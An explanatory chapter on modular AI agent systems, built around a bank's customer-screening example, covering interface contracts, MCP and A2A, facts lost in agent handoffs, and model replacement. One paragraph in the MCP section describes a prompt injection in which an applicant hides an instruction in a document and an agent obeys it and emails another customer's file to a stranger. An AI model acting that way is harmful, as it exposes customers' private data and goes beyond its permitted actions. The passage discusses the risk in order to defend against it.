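Two components need more from each other than a design rule about format. An interface contract sets out what a component assumes about its inputs, what it guarantees in return, which actions it may take and what evidence someone must keep. Assumptions and guarantees are familiar from programming. In the 1980s the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer proposed "design by contract", in which a program must deliver stated results if its caller meets stated preconditions. Limits on actions and requirements for evidence matter more when a component can act on its own, for example by sending a message or freezing an account.

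In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this for "skills", the packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs. Each skill would declare its goal, the types of its inputs and outputs, its preconditions, its effects on the outside world and its version. In a collection of 138,133 skill files from public software projects, nearly 99 per cent began with a structured header, but such a header typically holds only a name and a description, which isn't enough for another component to determine what the skill will return or change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the main benefit they expect, which is that an organisation could add skills and computing capacity independently.

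For the bank's screening step, the contract might look like this. The bank's threshold for flagging a match is a score of 80.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Assumptions | The customer record lists every director and everyone who owns at least 25 per cent. Each entry has the name in the agreed spelling, with all middle names, and in the original script if the papers show it. It also has a date of birth and a nationality. A field without an answer reads "not found". |
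| Guarantees | The tool returns a result for every name, including names without a match. It reports each match that scores 70 or more, with the entry on the sanctions list and the personal details that agree or conflict. Scores mean the same as when the bank last set its threshold. If the tool can't search a list, it returns an error. |
| Permitted actions | The tool may read the record and the official lists, and write its results to the case file. It may not contact the customer, open or refuse an account, or send the names elsewhere. |
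| Evidence | The log contains the names as the tool received them, the results, the time, the tool's version and the date of each list. The software that carries the messages writes the log. |

Without the guarantee about errors, an empty reply could mean either that the search found no match or that it didn't run. The lower limit of 70 lets the reviewer see near misses. The tool doesn't write its own log, because a fault in the tool might also corrupt the log.

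Programs can check some of these terms before the screening starts. The name-conversion program can compare a Russian name with its Cyrillic original and correct the spelling. If the papers contain only the Latin spelling, the bank would have to screen several possible spellings.

The assumption that the record lists every large owner is harder to check. A program can add up the listed direct owners' shares. If they total 80 per cent, no missing direct owner can hold 25 per cent. If they total 70 per cent, one could, and the file should be sent back. But this check can't detect a person whose small stakes through several companies add up to 25 per cent, so the contract can state the assumption without guaranteeing that it holds.

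The checks can be quick. Liu and colleagues cite another group's system whose fixed rules added 0.021 milliseconds per request. They treat this as a lower bound, since a full contract would also need checks on the format of each message. Once a bank has contracts for all its components, engineers can also reason about the whole system by comparing each component's guarantees with the next component's assumptions.

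### What the agent protocols standardise

Two open standards now cover part of this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Anthropic developed MCP in 2024. ITWeb's *Why your business should care about AI agents* reports that Anthropic gave it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Companies still do much of the work. A2A's technical steering committee has members from Amazon's cloud division, Cisco and Google, among others (Microsoft, 2026).

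MCP identifies its versions by date, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth version. A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

With MCP, the software around a model asks a server which tools it offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields the tool accepts and their types. The model picks a tool, and the software sends the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, also allows a server to publish a schema for its results. The results must then follow that schema, and the receiving software should check that they do.

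The July version also removed sessions, in which a server remembered earlier requests from the same connection. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity. A server that needs to remember a case gives the model an identifier, and the model passes it back with the next call. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another. In terms of modularity research, the change makes a hidden dependency between two calls visible, although the model must copy the identifier correctly.

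A2A begins with an "agent card", a file that lists an agent's name, address, login method and skills, with example requests for each skill. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent either answers directly or opens a task, which has one of eight statuses, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed". It returns its results as "artifacts", such as documents or tables. The sender sees only what the other agent returns and has no access to its tools, memory or reasoning. The inside of the agent is therefore a hidden choice, like the circuits of a System/360 processor.

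The protocols cover some parts of a contract much better than others.

| Part of a contract | MCP | A2A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | The fields a tool accepts, and a way to ask for missing ones | The formats an agent accepts, and a way to ask for missing information |
| Guarantees | The fields of the result, if the server declares them | The status of the task |
| Permitted actions | Login rules and optional hints about a tool's effects | Login rules |
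| Evidence | The server's own account of its name and version | The task's identifier and history |

### What they leave open

Neither protocol specifies what a message's contents mean. Suppose the bank changes its screening supplier. The old and new tools both return a field called "score" with a number from 0 to 100, so the new results pass the schema check. But the old score measured how similar two spellings were, and the new one estimates the probability that two people are the same. The bank's threshold of 80 now divides cases differently, and no software reports an error.

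The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, choose between MCP and A2A by asking who decides what the answer means. A data source behind MCP returns rows for the caller to interpret, while an agent behind A2A decides which tables to combine and how to define a measure. At Eon, the definition of an "active customer" can vary by team and region, so the answer depends on who is asking.

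A2A had no dedicated place for that person's identity. Eon's engineers put it inside the identifier that groups a conversation, which worked because they controlled both agents. They were still using version 0.3, and version 1.0 discourages clients from making up such identifiers unless they know how the other side will use them. The engineers also found that A2A provided too little information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, so they wrote their own extension to supply it. They would choose A2A again, mainly because the agent card lets a customer add an agent without Eon writing new code.

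MCP also leaves largely open what a tool is allowed to do. A server can attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that it may destroy some. In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that clients must not trust these hints unless they trust the server, because a tool labeled read-only could still delete files. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, a bank has to use network controls or run the tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Human approval is optional too, because the specification says that a person "should" be able to refuse a tool's use, not "must".

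Hints about single tools also can't describe the risk of a combination. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A bank's agent might search customer files, read documents that an applicant uploads and send email. Each tool is reasonable for some job, but an applicant could hide an instruction in a document, and the agent might follow it and email another customer's file to a stranger. As of March, five proposals for new hints or related features were open, and some would help software detect when a session has all three abilities.

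The interfaces still don't specify quality. A supplier writes its own agent card, and the fields on it don't include an error rate. Version 1.0 of A2A introduced signed cards (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026), so a bank can verify who issued a card but not whether the agent works as described. The status "completed" means that the agent has finished, but its answer may still be wrong. In MCP, a server's name and version are "self-reported and unverified", according to Model Context Protocol's programming reference, *mcp types*, and software should use them only for display, logging and debugging.

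The bank can avoid a lot of custom programming by using these protocols. It still has to write the parts of the contract that cover permissions, accuracy and what the scores mean, and put them in its own software or its agreements with suppliers.

### Facts that disappear in handoffs

The protocols also let an agent decide what to include when it hands over a case. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested how much this freedom matters. Their benchmark, Fiducia-bench, simulates an analyst at a retail bank who talks to a customer, looks up records and then approves the case, freezes it or escalates it to someone with more authority.

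The 100 task variants came from five scenarios, with different customers, countries, amounts and ownership shares. These details can change the correct decision. Lowering a holding company's stake from 26 to 24 per cent, for example, means the bank no longer has to look into its owners. Fixed code checked every action against ten bank rules, using the records as they stood at that moment. The simulated environment wrote the log and recorded which component had acted, so the agents couldn't misreport it.

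Li and Wang compared three architectures. In the first, one agent handled the whole case. In the second, an intake agent talked to the customer, a research agent investigated, and a third agent decided. The research and deciding agents each saw only the previous agent's written summary. In the third, an orchestrator assigned work to subagents with limited tools and saw only their reports. All three architectures used the same tools and bank rules.

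Of the 626 episodes, 596 were in the main experiment, 300 with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and 296 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The other 30 tested whether agents did better with the bank's rules in their instructions or with a search tool for looking them up. Those runs showed no systematic difference, but they covered only the five original scenarios.

The researchers listed the facts that each correct decision depended on. They counted a fact as lost if an agent had discovered it but a handoff omitted it before it reached the agent that had to act on it. The table shows the tasks in which a fact had to cross two boundaries in the divided designs and none in the single-agent design.

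| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 lost | 9 of 16 lost (56%) | 22 of 26 lost (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 lost | 1 of 30 lost (3%) | 1 of 18 lost (6%) |

With the weaker model, the orchestrator design discovered relevant facts in 27 of 100 episodes, compared with 16 or 18 for the single agent (the paper gives both counts). Li and Wang suggest that delegation leads to more targeted questions. But with GPT-4.1 mini, the count was 16 for the orchestrator and 34 for the single agent, so this benefit may be limited to one model.

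### Missed and needless escalation

The lost facts caused opposite errors in two of the scenarios. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B with an orchestrator.

| | Hidden owner | Harmless name match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact that an agent discovered | Another person owns enough of the company to need screening | The customer shares a name with a politically exposed person, but has a different birth date and nationality |
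| Times the fact was lost | 8 of 10 | 14 of 16 |
| What the deciding agent received | No sign of another owner | A name match with nothing to rule it out |
| Error | Nobody screened the owner, and the case was not escalated | The agent escalated a harmless case |

A politically exposed person is someone in a prominent public role, such as a minister, whom banks must examine more closely because of the risk of bribery. Under the benchmark's rules, a documented difference in both birth date and nationality is enough to reject a match, and the agent must not escalate.

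In both scenarios, an agent left a seemingly secondary fact out of its summary, and the deciding agent applied the rule to what remained. If the summary omits an owner, there is no one to screen, so the case looks clean. If it doesn't mention that the birth dates differ, the name match stays unresolved and the case looks risky. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing fact would have raised suspicion or removed it.

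A stricter deciding agent would therefore not solve the problem, because it would escalate even more harmless matches and still have no reason to ask about an owner it had never heard of. Li and Wang scored both kinds of error so that an agent couldn't do well by escalating everything. They also point out that the component that breaks the rule is often not the one that lost the fact, so an investigation of only the final decision would blame the wrong part.

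### How far to trust the result

For the weaker model, the difference between the single agent and the pipeline is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If the facts were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But many task variants are copies of the same scenario with different details, so the facts aren't independent. All 26 facts behind the orchestrator design's 85 per cent come from just two scenarios, which contributed the 10 and 16 facts shown in the table above.

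The results for GPT-4.1 mini are much less certain, because one loss in 18 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 27 per cent. The data can't show whether the stronger model loses facts more often in a divided design, since one loss in 30 and one in 18 are barely distinguishable from none in 27.

Li and Wang also report that the agents fully succeeded in only 8 of the 596 main episodes (1.3 per cent), where success meant finishing the task without a critical violation and escalating correctly. Nearly half of the episodes ended early, presumably because each agent system had a limit of 25 steps. The simulated customer followed a script and responded to particular phrases, so an agent could miss a fact by asking for it in the wrong words. Neither model was at the frontier in August 2026, and all the tasks concerned customer checks at a bank. The experiment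 supports the claim that handoffs can lose decisive facts, but it doesn't reliably show how often this would happen with the models a bank would use now.

### Structured handoffs

Li and Wang suggest, but did not test, a structured handoff that would specify what a summary must contain. The instructions in their experiment warned each agent that the next one would see only its summary, but did not list the facts to include. Better instructions or a fixed form might therefore have prevented many of the losses.

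A form for the bank's cases would have a field for each fact that could change the decision.

| Field | Entry for the harmless name match |
| --- | --- |
| Owners of 25 per cent or more | None besides the customer |
| Name matches | One, with a politically exposed person |
| Details that agree | Name |
| Details that conflict | Date of birth, nationality |
| Source of each detail | Passport, page 2; entry on the screening list |
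| Checks not done | None |

Software can reject a form with an empty field, so an agent can't leave out the conflicting details merely because they seem unimportant. To omit them, it would have to write something false or state that it didn't check. The separate field for missing checks keeps the next agent from assuming that an unmentioned check found no problems.

A fixed form omits whatever its designers forgot to include, such as the saved preferences missing from Gemini CLI's summary format. The form should therefore have room for other findings and link to the original documents. Liu and colleagues cite a study of financial decisions in which working only from summaries led to more disagreement than rereading the source. Restoring the source later recovered only part of the lost performance.

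The bank can test a form by running old cases with known answers both with free summaries and with the form, then counting missed and needless escalations separately. A convincing test would need many more facts than Fiducia-bench had. If free summaries lose 6 per cent of the decisive facts and the form loses 2 per cent, the bank needs about 370 discovered facts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

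## Replacing, adding and removing modules

The parts of a system will change even if it has clear contracts and handoff forms. The bank's staff will want a better document search, and its suppliers will withdraw old models. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), one company with more than a dozen products built on language models has to move to a new model roughly every 12 months, before the hosting platform removes the old one.

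### Six operations on modules

Baldwin and Clark described six operations that designers can carry out on a modular system.

| Operation | What the designer does | Example in an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | Divides one part into several modules | A team divides a research assistant into an agent, a document connection and a reporting tool |
| Substituting | Replaces a module with another that does the same job | The bank buys its screening tool from a different supplier |
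| Augmenting | Adds a module with a new function | A company adds a monitor that warns an agent when its task is going wrong |
| Excluding | Leaves a module out | A software company sells a coding agent without the tool for deleting databases |
| Inverting | Takes a function out of several modules and puts it in one shared module | Two of the bank's departments give up their own name-conversion programs and share one |
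| Porting | Adapts a module to work in another system | The bank moves the same language model to a different cloud host |

Their examples come from the history of computers. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, was an augmentation of the personal computer, and Lotus 1-2-3 and later Microsoft Excel were substitutions for VisiCalc.

In *From Overload to Insights*, Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026) split an AI assistant for scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray research facility in northern Germany, into four components: the agent, its connection to the computing cluster, its connections to documents, and a tool for reporting to staff. Because AI products change quickly, the team required each component to be easy to replace, and compared free products for each. One candidate for the cluster connection, a Model Context Protocol server, seemed a good choice in principle, but the team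 couldn't use it with the cluster because the other software it needed did not fit the configuration.

Designers who add a module can misjudge why it helps. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Panthi and Abdelfattah added a monitor to an agent's workflow, after which agents completed more tasks. But when they moved the same number of warnings to other moments, they estimated that the timing had an effect of only 0.88 percentage points (95 per cent interval −4.39 to 6.14). The gain seems to have come from the recovery information included with each warning. A designer who responded to the first result by buying a more accurate detector might have improved the wrong part.

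Porting can change a model's behaviour even when its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts also store a model's weights at different numerical precisions, and only one of the seven hosts the paper examined published the precision for each model.

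The six operations never became a working tool for engineers. Baldwin now thinks that people plan changes in groups, and that one change may be worthless without another. For example, the bank may gain nothing from moving to a newer model until someone also rewrites the instructions and resets the screening threshold, so those three changes belong in one replacement.

### Parts that fit but are not interchangeable

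A new part can satisfy the written interface and still disrupt the system, because other parts rely on behaviour that nobody specified. The bank's screening threshold, for example, came to depend on how the old model spelled Russian names. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour, documented or not. A language model's observable behaviour includes the length, order and wording of its answers and which requests it refuses.

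Replacing a part with a larger, newer one can make a system worse at first. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained three small language models as a team, then replaced the smallest (1.5 billion weights) with a newer one (8 billion). The team's score on competition mathematics immediately fell by 18 per cent, then recovered gradually with more training. When the researchers first adjusted the new model on 500 sample contexts, most of the drop disappeared.

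Old records can create a similar dependency. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) covers agents that work over several sessions and keep the history. When a model with 4 billion weights took over from one with 27 billion, it scored 47.5 on web shopping if it inherited the full history and 10.7 if it inherited only a summary. It scored about 13 when it had done all the sessions itself. A bank that tested a cheaper model on half-finished cases would therefore overrate it, because those cases contain the old model's work.

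### Ariane 5

A part can also depend on unstated facts about its surroundings. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved and broke up about 39 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

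The software in each unit included a function that aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the team could restart it without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

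The function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those values had physical limits or a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and both units shut down, the backup first. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

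The supplier had followed its specification, which required a unit's processor to stop after any error. Stopping makes sense when one unit has a random hardware fault and the other is healthy, but here both ran the same faulty software. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so no test of the unit by itself used that trajectory. Simulations of complete flights used software models of the two units, partly because the project considered the real ones already qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

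The Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and, more generally, running no unneeded software in flight. It also recommended testing with as much real equipment as possible, identifying every implicit assumption about the software's input values, and including trajectory data in the specifications. The bank could apply this advice before it ports its customer check to a new branch in Cairo. Its screening threshold suits the names of its present customers, but the same Arabic name often has many Latin spellings, so the bank should first run the whole check on real Egyptian company files.

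### Testing one replacement at a time

Measuring the effect of replacing a module requires keeping the rest of the system the same. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robots. Each task had four phases (reaching, grasping, lifting and placing), and a separate neural network controlled the robot in each. To imitate a supplier retraining a part, the researchers trained four versions of every network by the same method from different random starting points. They swapped one version for another and ran the robot with each from the same 100 starting positions, so that neither version would look better because it had easier positions.

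In the main task, two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. The table shows the results for the network that controls reaching. The last four columns give the change in the success rate, in percentage points, when each version replaces the one in use.

| Version in use | Success before the swap | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16% | – | −3 | +12 | +52 |
| B | 19% | +10 | – | +29 | +55 |
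| C | 31% | −23 | −31 | – | +46 |
| D | 71% | −54 | −59 | −31 | – |

The 12 changes range from a loss of 59 points to a gain of 55, but they average only a quarter of a point, and a statistical test of the average found no effect (p = 0.90). Version D succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts when it controlled the robot throughout, and none of the others exceeded 27 per cent, so swapping D in raised the success rate and swapping it out lowered it. The gains and losses cancel partly because Qin and colleagues swapped every pair of versions in both directions, whereas suppliers mostly move their customers one way. But gains and losses can also cancel within a single update, if the new version is better on some inputs and worse on others.

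A better part does not always help the system. In a door-opening task, a good grasping network raised one robot's success rate from 0 to 83 per cent. A good placing network did not help the same robot, because it failed before the placing phase began.

Testing the whole system after every change takes a lot of work, so Qin and colleagues looked for a test that takes less. They considered 48 possible replacements in the peg task, 24 of which should have been refused because they did not improve the robot's success rate. One method tested the old and new parts alone and accepted the new one if it scored no more than five points below the old. Full retesting ran the complete robot and allowed the same five-point drop. A combined method used the parts' separate scores when they differed by at least ten points and otherwise ran the complete robot.

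| Method | Correct decisions | Bad replacements accepted | Cost per decision, relative to full retesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test the part alone | 36 of 48 | 11 of 24 | None, since each solo score serves many decisions |
| Full retesting | 36 of 48 | 12 of 24 | 100% |
| Combined | 39 of 48 | 9 of 24 | 50% |

The combined method's lead over full retesting could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The combined method did better than spending the same money on full tests of randomly chosen replacements, which gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time on average (p = 0.039). Full retesting looks weak mainly because the researchers let it accept drops of up to five points, while the correct answers allowed none. This difference explains all 12 of its errors. In an earlier test with only 30 starting positions, full retesting was ahead, with 87.5 per cent correct against 75 per cent for the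 combined method. The main comparison also covers only one simulated task.

Before it runs any test, the bank should therefore decide how large a drop in performance it will accept, and it should accept no increase in missed sanctions matches. It can't save much money with solo tests, because a language model can't do the whole customer check alone the way one network can control a robot for a whole attempt.

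### Model updates behind the same name

Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing the name customers use to call it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this problem when they found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

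Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine model providers tell their customers about such changes. One DeepSeek model name covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Five providers documented a way to request a fixed version, and four listed changes in behaviour by version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report. These counts rely on public documents scored by one person, although a second researcher audited the evidence.

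Customers may also update because they expect a newer model in the same family to do the job at least as well. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, using models that grade how well a passage of text answers a search query. They gave the older and newer models the same instructions and compared their grades with those of human judges. The effect of the update depended on the instructions. With one set, exact agreement fell from 55.8 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. With another, which broke the judgement into smaller questions, it rose from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent.

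An update can also make a model get wrong what it previously got right, even when its average performance improves. Under the first set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7 per cent of the passages that the older version had graded correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such losses negative flips. For example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

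Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small models whose weights are public. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming problems, each update broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 answers that the old version had got right. They looked for a signal that would predict these losses. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Most of these signals require access to a model's internal values, which the bank wouldn't have for a closed commercial model, so it would have to find the broken answers by testing.

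### A replacement procedure for the bank

If the bank wants to replace its language model with a newer one, it can divide the work into five steps and agree beforehand on what would stop each one.

| Step | What the bank does | Warning sign that stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record the version | Writes down the exact version and settings of every part, in the old system and the new | The supplier offers only a name that it can later attach to a different model |
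| Run paired tests | Puts the same files, with known answers, through both systems | The new system misses a sanctioned person whom the old one caught |
| Test the neighbouring parts | Compares what the screening tool, the deciding component and the reviewer receive and do | The model scores better, but results elsewhere get worse |
| Release in stages | Runs both systems side by side, then gives the new one a growing share of the decisions | The two systems disagree more often than they did on recent files in the tests |
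| Keep a way back | Keeps the old system ready and lists every case that the new one has decided | A rehearsal of the return fails, or the supplier will withdraw the old model before the trial ends |

The record has to cover the instructions, the search collection and the thresholds as well as the model. Replicate, one of the hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later confirm that nothing has changed. If the supplier provides only a name that can be reassigned to a different version, the bank should look for another way to buy the model. If there is none, it can run the same set of files through the model every week to detect changes.

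For the paired tests, *RADE* (2026) recommends a lasting set of files, which the bank reuses for every update, and a fresh set that resembles current requests. It also defines a simple measure of drift,

*D* = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request.

*D* shows how many files someone needs to read. A high *D* is not a fault in itself, because the new outcomes may be better. Suppose the lasting set contains 300 files that should raise a warning.

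| | New system warns | New system misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system warns | 279 | 6 |
| Old system misses | 9 | 6 |

The new system catches 288 and the old one 285, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *D* is 15 in 300, or 5 per cent. The bank should run the old system twice on the same files, because a model's output can vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repeated runs of the same version differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. If the old system's two runs differ on only two of the 300 files, most of the 15 changes are real. Staff should then read the six new misses. If all six involve Russian names, staff have probably found the spelling problem.

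The bank should test the new model with instructions that suit it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio runs a set of test tasks on a new model, rewrites the instructions for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until all of them pass. It then runs its current workload and adds to the test set if anything fails. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this method cut that to a couple of weeks. The bank should keep the fresh files out of the rewriting and use them to check the new instructions, which may suit only the files that staff have already seen.

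*D* compares only outcomes, so it would miss a summary that leaves out an owner who is not on any list. The tests of neighbouring parts therefore have to compare the names that reach the screening tool, the scores it returns and the file the reviewer reads. Some test cases should include earlier summaries by the old model and others should not, because the new model may depend on those summaries. The bank can automate these tests with what *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls a compatibility gate, which blocks an update that fails a required test until somebody has reviewed it.

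A small first release would reveal little, because 5 per cent of the bank's 2,000 applications a year is 100 files, too few to show a rare error. The bank would do better to run both systems on every application for a few months and use only the old one's decisions. Staff would then need to read only the files on which the two disagree.

If the bank returns to the old system, it also loses the new one's better results on some cases. Sheng and Lu tried sending only the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, but only one of the three examples they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The bank should therefore plan to restore the old model, instructions and threshold together. By then, the customer database will contain "Evdokimov" and other spellings from the new model, which don't suit the old threshold. After the return, the bank has to convert those names and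 rescreen every customer it accepted during the trial.

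## Coordinating changes that cross module boundaries

The bank's replacement procedure suits new parts that keep the old interfaces. Other improvements require changing the links between parts, and people who each look after one part can easily miss these improvements. The staff who run the document search could improve it for years without learning that the screening tool would reject far more false matches if it also received each director's place of birth.

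In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied changes that cross module boundaries. An architectural innovation changes how a product's components work together but keeps the main idea behind each component. Henderson and Clark used the example of a ceiling fan maker to show how it differs from other kinds of innovation.

| | Links between components stay the same | Links change |
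| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas behind the components stay the same | Incremental: a better blade for the ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
| Ideas change | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

Like a ceiling fan, a portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system. But its motor sits in the room, and the motor's size, the blade's dimensions and the housing's weight affect one another differently.

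Much of what experienced ceiling fan engineers know about how the parts interact is built into their routines. The motor and blade engineers report to the same supervisor and meet every week. The designers of the control system ask about the motor's torque but never its materials. When a fan is too loud, everyone looks first at the motor and the housing. These routines save time while the architecture stays the same. When the architecture changes, the routines lead engineers to look in the wrong places, and the engineers may not notice because they follow them without thinking.

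In the 1970s, for example, a car maker's engineers used their usual methods to design a bonnet from a new steel that allowed thinner panels. In tests, the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. The old methods had worked with the old steel, though nobody knew quite why.

### How leading firms missed architectural changes

Henderson and Clark tested their idea on photolithographic aligners, which transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. They collected data on sales and research spending for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed, but the way the parts worked together changed four times, and each time a different company took the lead. The shares in the table are of all sales of that type of aligner up to 1986.

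| Machine | How it works | Leader's share | Previous leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separates mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, not among the listed sellers |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors scan the mask's image onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one patch of the wafer at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
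| Second-generation stepper | Larger lenses, with a new alignment at each patch | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

In 1973, Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners and became the first firm to sell one that could also work with a gap between the mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only separates the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, so its accuracy matters little. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask at exactly the right distance from the wafer, and exactly parallel to it, while the light is on. How well it does this depends on how it fits together with the rest of the machine.

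Kasper's engineers modified the old gap mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about inaccurate results, the firm blamed errors in the customers' own processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. Canon then introduced its proximity aligner, and a team at Kasper assessed it by the criteria the firm used for its own machines and called it "merely a copy". Canon had redesigned the gap mechanism, but the Kasper team did not consider that part important. Kasper's sales fell steadily until the firm left the industry in 1981.

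GCA at first called Nikon's stepper a copy. It struggled to respond even after recognising the threat, because its engineers worked in departments organised by component. Nikon had improved how the optical system fitted into the machine, and hardly anyone at GCA was responsible for that. Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately forecast how each component of the stepper would improve, but they didn't foresee how better lenses and better coatings would reinforce each other.

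Kasper had other troubles, including faulty automatic alignment and several changes of top management. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it had several examples of architectural innovation, and they asked people in 1987 and 1988 to recall decisions up to 25 years old. Their study is therefore better evidence of how a leading firm can miss such a change than of how often firms do.

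### Mirroring and Conway's law

GCA's departments matched the components of its machine. This is an example of mirroring, a match between the dependencies in a system and the ties among the people or firms that build it. In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, an idea now known as Conway's law. Two components rarely work together by chance, so a working link between them suggests that their designers talked. At about the same time, the organisation theorist James Thompson thought that the tasks should shape the organisation, with managers grouping people whose tasks depend on one another.

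The bank could check for mirroring by drawing a second table with the same rows and columns as its design structure matrix and marking each cell where the people in charge of the two parts talk regularly. If the system is mirrored, the marks will fall in the same cells of both tables.

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of mirroring. Of these, 68 asked whether technical dependencies and organisational ties matched.

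| What the researchers studied | Studies | Match | Partial match | No match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole industries over time | 7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Work inside one firm | 16 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| How firms manage knowledge | 6 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| All studies of firms | 50 | 70% | 22% | 8% |
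| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 28% | 17% | 56% |

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save attention, because it puts people in contact where problems are most likely to arise. The other 74 studies asked whether mirroring improves results, and 64 of those concerned firms. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 and badly in six. In five of the six, the firms had fallen into what Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring trap, as Kasper and GCA did.

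Organisations without mirroring did well in 13 studies and badly in ten. All ten failures came from premature modularisation, in which a firm divides the work before it understands the dependencies.

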